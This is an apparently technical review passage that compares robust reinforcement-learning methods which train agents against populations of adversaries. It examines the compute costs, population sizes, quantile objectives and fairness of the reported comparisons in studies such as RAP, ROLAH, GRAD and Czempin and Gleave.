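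In its general form, variational optimisation relies on the inequality

$$\min_{\phi}J(\theta,\phi)\;\le\;\min_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim q_\lambda}\big[J(\theta,\phi)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ holds the parameters of the distribution $q_\lambda$. The average over a distribution can't be lower than the return under the worst adversary, so the right side is never more pessimistic than the left. Averaging also smooths out small bumps that can trap gradient methods. But if $q_\lambda$ can shrink to a single point, the best choice for the adversary is to shrink onto the worst disturbance, and the mixture disappears. Something has to keep the distribution wide.

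Dong and colleagues search for the worst-case distribution over adversaries, then train the agent to maximise a lower quantile of its return under that distribution. The 5% quantile, for instance, is the return that the agent exceeds in 95% of rollouts. In the earlier example, a fast agent earns 200 against one adversary in ten and 3,500 against the rest, while a cautious agent always earns 2,300. With equal weight on each adversary, the fast agent's 5% quantile is 200, so training on that quantile favours the cautious agent. Training on the 20% quantile favours the fast agent, whose return at that quantile is 3,500.

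Unlike ROLAH's average over the worst few adversaries, a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If the worst 4% of returns fell from 2,000 to 0, the 5% quantile wouldn't change, but the average of the worst 5% would fall by 1,600. Training on the quantile therefore doesn't reward an agent for making its rarest failures less severe. This is reasonable if those failures come from implausible disturbances, but dangerous otherwise.

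Dong and colleagues report a significant improvement over existing robust methods. They also propose a simplified version that needs less computation and reportedly performs only minimally worse. Even clearly outperforming RAP wouldn't show that a distribution can replace a population, because the method also changes what the agent optimises. A fairer test would train RAP's agent on the same quantile.

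### A stochastic adversary for teams

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same kind of overfitting in teams of cooperating agents. Its adversary changes what the agents observe, but doesn't apply forces or alter their motor commands.

The method, ATSA, splits the attack between a "director", which chooses how the agents' behaviour should change, and a generator, which alters their observations to cause that change. The generator is trained to minimise the gap between the actual change in the agents' policy and the one the director chose. The director is rewarded for lowering the team's reward and for keeping its own choices random, as measured by their entropy. The entropy term encourages it to spread its probability over several damaging choices instead of always making the same one.

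Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum under the assumptions of their framework, and report that ATSA outperformed the leading methods in StarCraft II battles and driving scenarios. The result supports randomising a single adversary to reduce overfitting. It is doubtful that this would carry over to the wind problem, because randomising the choice at each step doesn't produce a disturbance that lasts for a whole rollout. Persistence may also matter less for observation attacks than for physical pushes, because one well-timed false reading can do serious damage.

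### Comparing the two at equal cost

None of these results answers the question Vinitsky and colleagues asked. Kamalaruban and colleagues didn't compare against a population. The Duke team's 2023 experiments compared ROLAH with RAP and RARL but not with a randomised adversary. ATSA attacks a different part of the system, and the 2025 variational method combines its distribution with a new objective for the agent.

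The missing experiment would compare agents trained against RAP's three adversaries, agents trained against a single network that receives one of three values of $z$ per rollout, and agents trained against the same network with $z$ redrawn at every step. All three groups would have the same disturbance limits, number of simulated steps and tuning effort. The updates would also take a similar amount of compute for networks of equal size, since a batch of 100,000 steps trains either one adversary network on all the data or three on about a third each.

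Newly trained attackers would then test every finished agent. If agents trained with a fixed $z$ matched RAP's, and those trained with a constantly changing $z$ did worse, lasting mixtures would explain much of RAP's benefit. If RAP's agents outperformed both, the separate networks must contribute something more, most likely extra chances of finding a strong attack. It would also help to record what the randomised adversary does for each value of $z$, because a network that learned to ignore $z$ would be equivalent to a single adversary.

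## Population size and computing cost

Training against ten adversaries can take about as much computing as training against one, or ten times as much, depending on how the designer divides the work. Simulator steps measure how much experience the training uses. Each network that learns needs its own gradient updates, which adjust its parameters. Memory must hold all the networks and any rollouts not yet used. Elapsed time also depends on how many processors share the work.

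A training run can take longer but use less computing if it runs on fewer processor cores. When Vinitsky and colleagues tuned RAP, each run took about 8 hours on 11 cores, or about 88 core-hours. Their final runs took about 12 hours on 6 cores, or about 72 core-hours.

### RAP's fixed budget

RAP collects 100,000 simulator steps per batch for 700 batches, or 70 million steps, regardless of population size. Adding adversaries therefore leaves less training data for each one. The last column of the table shows how many steps RAP would need to keep each adversary's share from shrinking.

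| Adversaries | Steps per adversary, per batch | Steps per adversary, whole run | Steps needed for full shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 70 million | 70 million |
| 3 | 33,000 | 23 million | 210 million |
| 5 | 20,000 | 14 million | 350 million |
| 11 | 9,000 | 6.4 million | 770 million |

If the hopper stays up for all 1,000 steps, a batch holds 100 rollouts, and each of eleven adversaries learns from about nine of them. Because the random error in a gradient estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, each adversary's estimate is about 3.3 times as noisy as a lone adversary's would be.

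Vinitsky and colleagues write that a population adds no running time compared with a single adversary, because a computer can process the adversaries' calculations together. Only one adversary also acts in each rollout, so each simulated step needs one action from the agent and one from an adversary, as with a single adversary.

The total number of gradient updates also stays the same as the population grows. RAP splits its data into groups of 640 steps and makes one update per group. RLlib, the software library RAP uses, normally interprets the listed setting as ten passes through each batch. If that holds here, the agent gets about 1,560 updates. A single adversary also gets about 1,560, while three adversaries get about 520 each and eleven get about 140 each.

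For a fixed total number of training steps, a larger population of adversaries doesn't require more simulation, but only because each adversary is trained less. Giving each of eleven adversaries as much training as a single adversary would receive would take eleven times as much simulation. Extra processors could keep the elapsed time down, but they would cost more money.

The reported times are too coarse to show a small overhead. Vinitsky and colleagues list 8 hours for runs with zero, one, three and five adversaries. A run with no adversary needs only about half the gradient updates, so it should have been at least slightly faster.

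Computing was cheap at this scale. The final runs for one method on one robot produced ten agents and took 24 machine-hours, which cost roughly $7 at about $0.30 per machine-hour. The main experiments, including tuning, took 600 machine-hours and cost about $180.

Memory was a bigger problem, since the machines ran out of it at eleven adversaries. A likely cause is that RLlib gives every parallel process its own copy of every policy, and several training runs shared each machine. The networks themselves are too small to be the main cause. With RLlib's default layers, one adversary for Hopper has about 140,000 parameters, including the part that estimates future return, so eleven take up about 6 megabytes, or perhaps 20 with the optimiser's records.

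### Why three adversaries did best on Hopper

Vinitsky and colleagues expected the benefit of adding adversaries to shrink as the population grew. More adversaries can represent more kinds of disturbance, but each one gets less training, and the agent may learn to exploit the undertrained ones. They tested this on Hopper with ten training runs for each population size. The average return on the held-out friction tests rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined.

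The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for the rise. From three to five adversaries, the average fell by only 33 points, or 2%, while the standard deviation on many individual tests was between 600 and 900. The results for larger populations appear only in a chart without error bars. On Half-Cheetah, five adversaries did better than three. The experiment therefore supports diminishing returns on Hopper, but not a general rule that three adversaries is best.

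Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain why the returns diminish. A larger population changes both the number of opponents the agent has to handle and the amount of training each opponent gets. Giving each of eleven adversaries a full share of training would separate the two effects, but it would take 770 million steps per agent.

Another control would need no extra simulation. Researchers could keep three adversaries but let each one learn from only 9,000 of its steps per batch, while the agent still learns from all 100,000. If these agents performed as badly as agents trained against eleven adversaries, the smaller share of data per adversary would probably explain the decline. If they performed as well as ordinary three-adversary agents, the decline would need another explanation, perhaps that the agent needs more training when it faces more adversaries.

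### Giving every opponent a full share

Czempin and Gleave avoided undertrained opponents by giving each one as many training steps as the agent. They studied players competing in two small games rather than disturbances to a robot. Their method alternates between training each opponent against the frozen agent and training the agent against all the frozen opponents.

With $n$ opponents and $S$ steps per policy, training takes

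$$(n+1)\,S$$

steps. In these experiments $S$ was 25 million. An agent with 80 opponents therefore took about 2 billion steps, compared with 25 million for an agent trained by self-play.

For each population size, Czempin and Gleave trained five agents, then trained three new attackers against each agent. The attackers trained for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the agents. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a light beam, and an attack succeeds when the attacker's average return rises above zero. Attacks against self-play agents succeeded in fewer than 15 million steps on average.

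Czempin and Gleave tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Attackers generally needed more training as the population grew, though the results were noisy and the later increases helped less. With 80 opponents, the compute needed to train the agent rose 81-fold, while the compute needed to attack it less than doubled.

The second game, Simple Push, gave a very different result. One player, the defender, knows which of two landmarks is the target. The other, the aggressor, doesn't know, but has to get close to the target and keep the defender away from it. In the original game, attackers couldn't outperform ordinary opponents, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel that lets each player send one of 50 signals to the other. The signals have no effect on the game, but an attacker can use them to confuse its opponent.

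When attackers took the defender's role, they earned almost twice as much reward against self-play agents as those agents' usual opponents did. Agents trained against a population were much more robust, and attackers needed at least as much training as these agents to outperform the agents' usual opponents. Populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 worked about equally well, although training took 75 million steps with two opponents and 425 million with sixteen.

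Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of high-level strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. They suggest that limited variety may also explain RAP's early peak, but their agents faced fully trained opponents and RAP's did not, so undertrained opponents could also explain it. The two explanations are hard to separate without a version of Laser Tag that divides a fixed number of training steps among the opponents.

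The experiments also lack a self-play baseline with the same total training budget. Czempin and Gleave argue that further self-play is usually of little use once an agent has converged. But some of their self-play agents happened to be robust, so a designer could instead use the budget to train many agents and keep the one that is hardest to exploit. Training one agent and attacking it once takes 75 million steps. The steps used to train one agent against 80 opponents would be enough to screen 27 self-play agents this way, though the chosen agent would need testing against further attackers in case it had been lucky.

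Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. For each setting, training 15 attackers for 50 million steps each takes 750 million steps, six times as many as it took to train the five self-play agents. RAP's eight friction tests need at most 160,000 steps per agent because they involve no training.

### Ranking adversaries and growing populations

ROLAH spends much of its simulation on finding out which adversaries are worst. Each iteration ranks all ten adversaries both before and after updating the worst three, then trains the agent on new rollouts with the worst three. If each adversary gets the same number of rollouts at every stage, this makes

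$$10+10+3=23$$

sets of rollouts, of which only three train the agent. In RAP, every rollout does. To give the agent the same amount of training data, ROLAH therefore needs about 7.7 times as many rollouts as RAP. It partly makes up for this with fewer gradient updates, since only three adversaries learn in each iteration.

Some of the ranking is unnecessary. By the second evaluation, the agent and seven of the adversaries haven't changed, so ROLAH could reuse those adversaries' earlier scores and need only 16 sets of rollouts instead of 23. Repeating the evaluation would reduce noise only if the algorithm averaged the two scores, but the published version uses just the new one.

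*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* doesn't give each method's running time or total number of steps, so ROLAH's lead over RAP against new attackers could partly reflect more simulation. "Efficient" in the title refers to approximating the worst adversary with a modest number of adversaries, not to the computation needed for training.

GRAD, the PSRO method, has to run its training rounds one after another, whereas RAP trains all its adversaries at the same time. Each new GRAD policy trains against a mixture that depends on all the earlier ones. Extra processors can speed up the training within a round, but it's hard to train the tenth adversary before the ninth exists.

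GRAD also has to fill in its payoff table. If both sides have 11 policies, the table has 121 entries. At 20 full-length rollouts per entry, that takes 2.4 million steps, none of which are used to train a policy.

Liang and colleagues trained GRAD for 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah, and for 20 million on Ant and Humanoid. They trained the baselines that alternate between one agent and one adversary for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on task difficulty. If the 2-million-step runs were on the three easier robots, GRAD had five times as many steps as these baselines there and twice as many on Ant and Humanoid.

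On a single V100 data-centre graphics processor, GRAD took about 20 hours for the easier robots and 40 hours for the harder ones. Liang and colleagues don't give times for the baselines. GRAD's times work out at about 140 steps per second, compared with about 2,400 for RAP's eight-hour runs. The hardware and networks differ too much for a fair comparison of speed, but the gap may also mean that the 10 million steps leave out some of the simulation, such as the rollouts for the payoff table.

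Because full runs took so long, Liang and colleagues first tuned GRAD's settings on an inverted pendulum, a much simpler task. GRAD might do better with settings chosen for each robot, so it may not have had every advantage, despite its extra steps.

### Charging for each opponent

RAP, ROLAH and Czempin and Gleave's method all fix the population size before training. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen and How, 2019) lets the size change during training and penalises large populations. The agent in that paper is an officer who must work out whether the other player is a friend or an enemy, and tag only enemies. Like Czempin and Gleave, Shen and How studied opposing players, not physical disturbances.

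The method makes one random change to the population at a time. It can remove an opponent and put it in reserve, bring one back, or swap an active opponent for one in reserve. To judge the result, it freezes the agent, trains a new opponent against it, and calculates

$$\rho=-r_{\text{agent}}+0.1\,r_{\text{opponent}}+K.$$

Here $r_{\text{agent}}$ and $r_{\text{opponent}}$ are the two players' average rewards after the new opponent has trained, and $K$ is the number of opponents in the population. Lower scores are better. Removing an opponent lowers $K$ by 1, so it improves the score if the reward terms worsen by less than 1 point.

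The method uses simulated annealing, which lets the search escape from poor choices early on. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and it accepts one that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls from 30 to 0.2. It accepts a change that raises the score by 3 points about 90% of the time at the starting temperature and almost never at the final one.

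The agent scored −14.4 against a newly trained opponent, compared with −15.6 without the resizing and −16.5 when trained against only one opponent. The resizing improved the reward by 1.2 points, slightly more than the penalty for one extra opponent.

The search itself may require a lot of computation. The temperature falls by 2.5% at a time. If it falls after every change, reaching the minimum takes about 200 changes, and each change requires training a new opponent. Shen and How's example population has four opponents, which gives only 15 non-empty combinations. Testing each once would take much less computation, although the best combination can shift as the agent learns.

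Shen and How state that the comparison used the same computational budget, but they don't break it down or say whether it includes the test opponents. The penalty is also a crude measure of computation because it counts opponents. It would penalize RAP for a fourth adversary that adds no simulator steps, but ignore the computation used to evaluate whether to keep that adversary.

### Training on graphics processors

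Newer simulators can run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor (GPU), which could make training against large populations much faster. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) used one of these simulators, Isaac Gym, to train 4,096 copies of a football-playing robot to jump at the same time. It cites a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times over simulators such as MuJoCo that run on ordinary processors.

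*HARL-A* (2025), a benchmark for robots that compete with each other, trained policies for 10 billion steps in a related simulator, IsaacLab. That is more than 140 times as many steps as RAP used, and about 13 times as many as eleven adversaries would need at 70 million steps each. The simulator's speed levelled off at around 5,000 parallel environments when each contained four sumo-wrestling robots, because the GPU has to calculate every robot's motion. A disturbance adversary should add much less work, since it only applies a force or alters a torque and has no body to simulate.

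A faster simulator doesn't shorten the time spent on gradient updates. Over a run, RAP makes about 2.2 million updates for the agent and its adversaries together. At an assumed millisecond each, they would take 36 minutes. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce eight hours of simulation to about five minutes, so the updates would then take longer than the simulation. Larger batches would help, and parallel simulation makes them easier to collect. With 4,096 simulated robots and eleven adversaries, each adversary could disturb about 370 robots at once.

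No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a population of disturbance adversaries this way. RAP's Hopper test would be an obvious one to repeat, because giving each of eleven adversaries a full share would no longer require much computation.

### Which gains came at equal cost

Few comparisons between populations and simpler methods kept even the number of simulator steps equal:

| Comparison | Simulator steps | Other costs |
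|---|---|---|
| RAP and one adversary | Equal, at 70 million | Same reported time |
| All earlier adversaries and only the latest (Quick and colleagues) | Equal, at 250,000 per round | Times not reported |
| Population and self-play (Czempin and Gleave) | $n+1$ times as many for the population | More networks to store and update |
| ROLAH and RAP | Totals not reported | Times not reported |
| GRAD and alternating training | Probably two to five times as many for GRAD | Time reported only for GRAD |
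| Resized and fixed populations (Shen and How) | Reportedly the same budget | No breakdown |

RAP's gain over a single adversary is the clearest example of more robustness from the same amount of computing. The 75% improvement on Hopper took no extra steps, but the tests varied friction instead of using newly trained attackers, which are a better measure of exploitability. Most comparisons that did use newly trained attackers had unequal or unknown computing budgets.

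The wind-turbine experiment by Quick and colleagues also kept the number of steps equal. Training only against the latest adversary produced the best worst-case performance, but controllers trained against all the earlier adversaries did best in nearly every round when the sensors were accurate or had only ordinary noise.

The other gains could still be real despite the unequal budgets. A method that gains robustness from extra computing is useful if the simpler method has stopped improving. GRAD's baselines may have stopped improving by 2 million steps, in which case another 8 million would have changed little. Liang and colleagues could have checked this by training the baselines for as long as GRAD, or by reporting GRAD's results at 2 million steps.

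Some later methods try to avoid the computation that a population requires. Dong and colleagues offer a version of their variational method that needs less computation, and Lee and Lee keep a single adversary and add only a second critic, which estimates the total force the adversary will use. Neither method has been compared with RAP at the same number of steps and updates, so it is unclear whether a designer with a fixed amount of computation should train several adversaries or train one adversary better.
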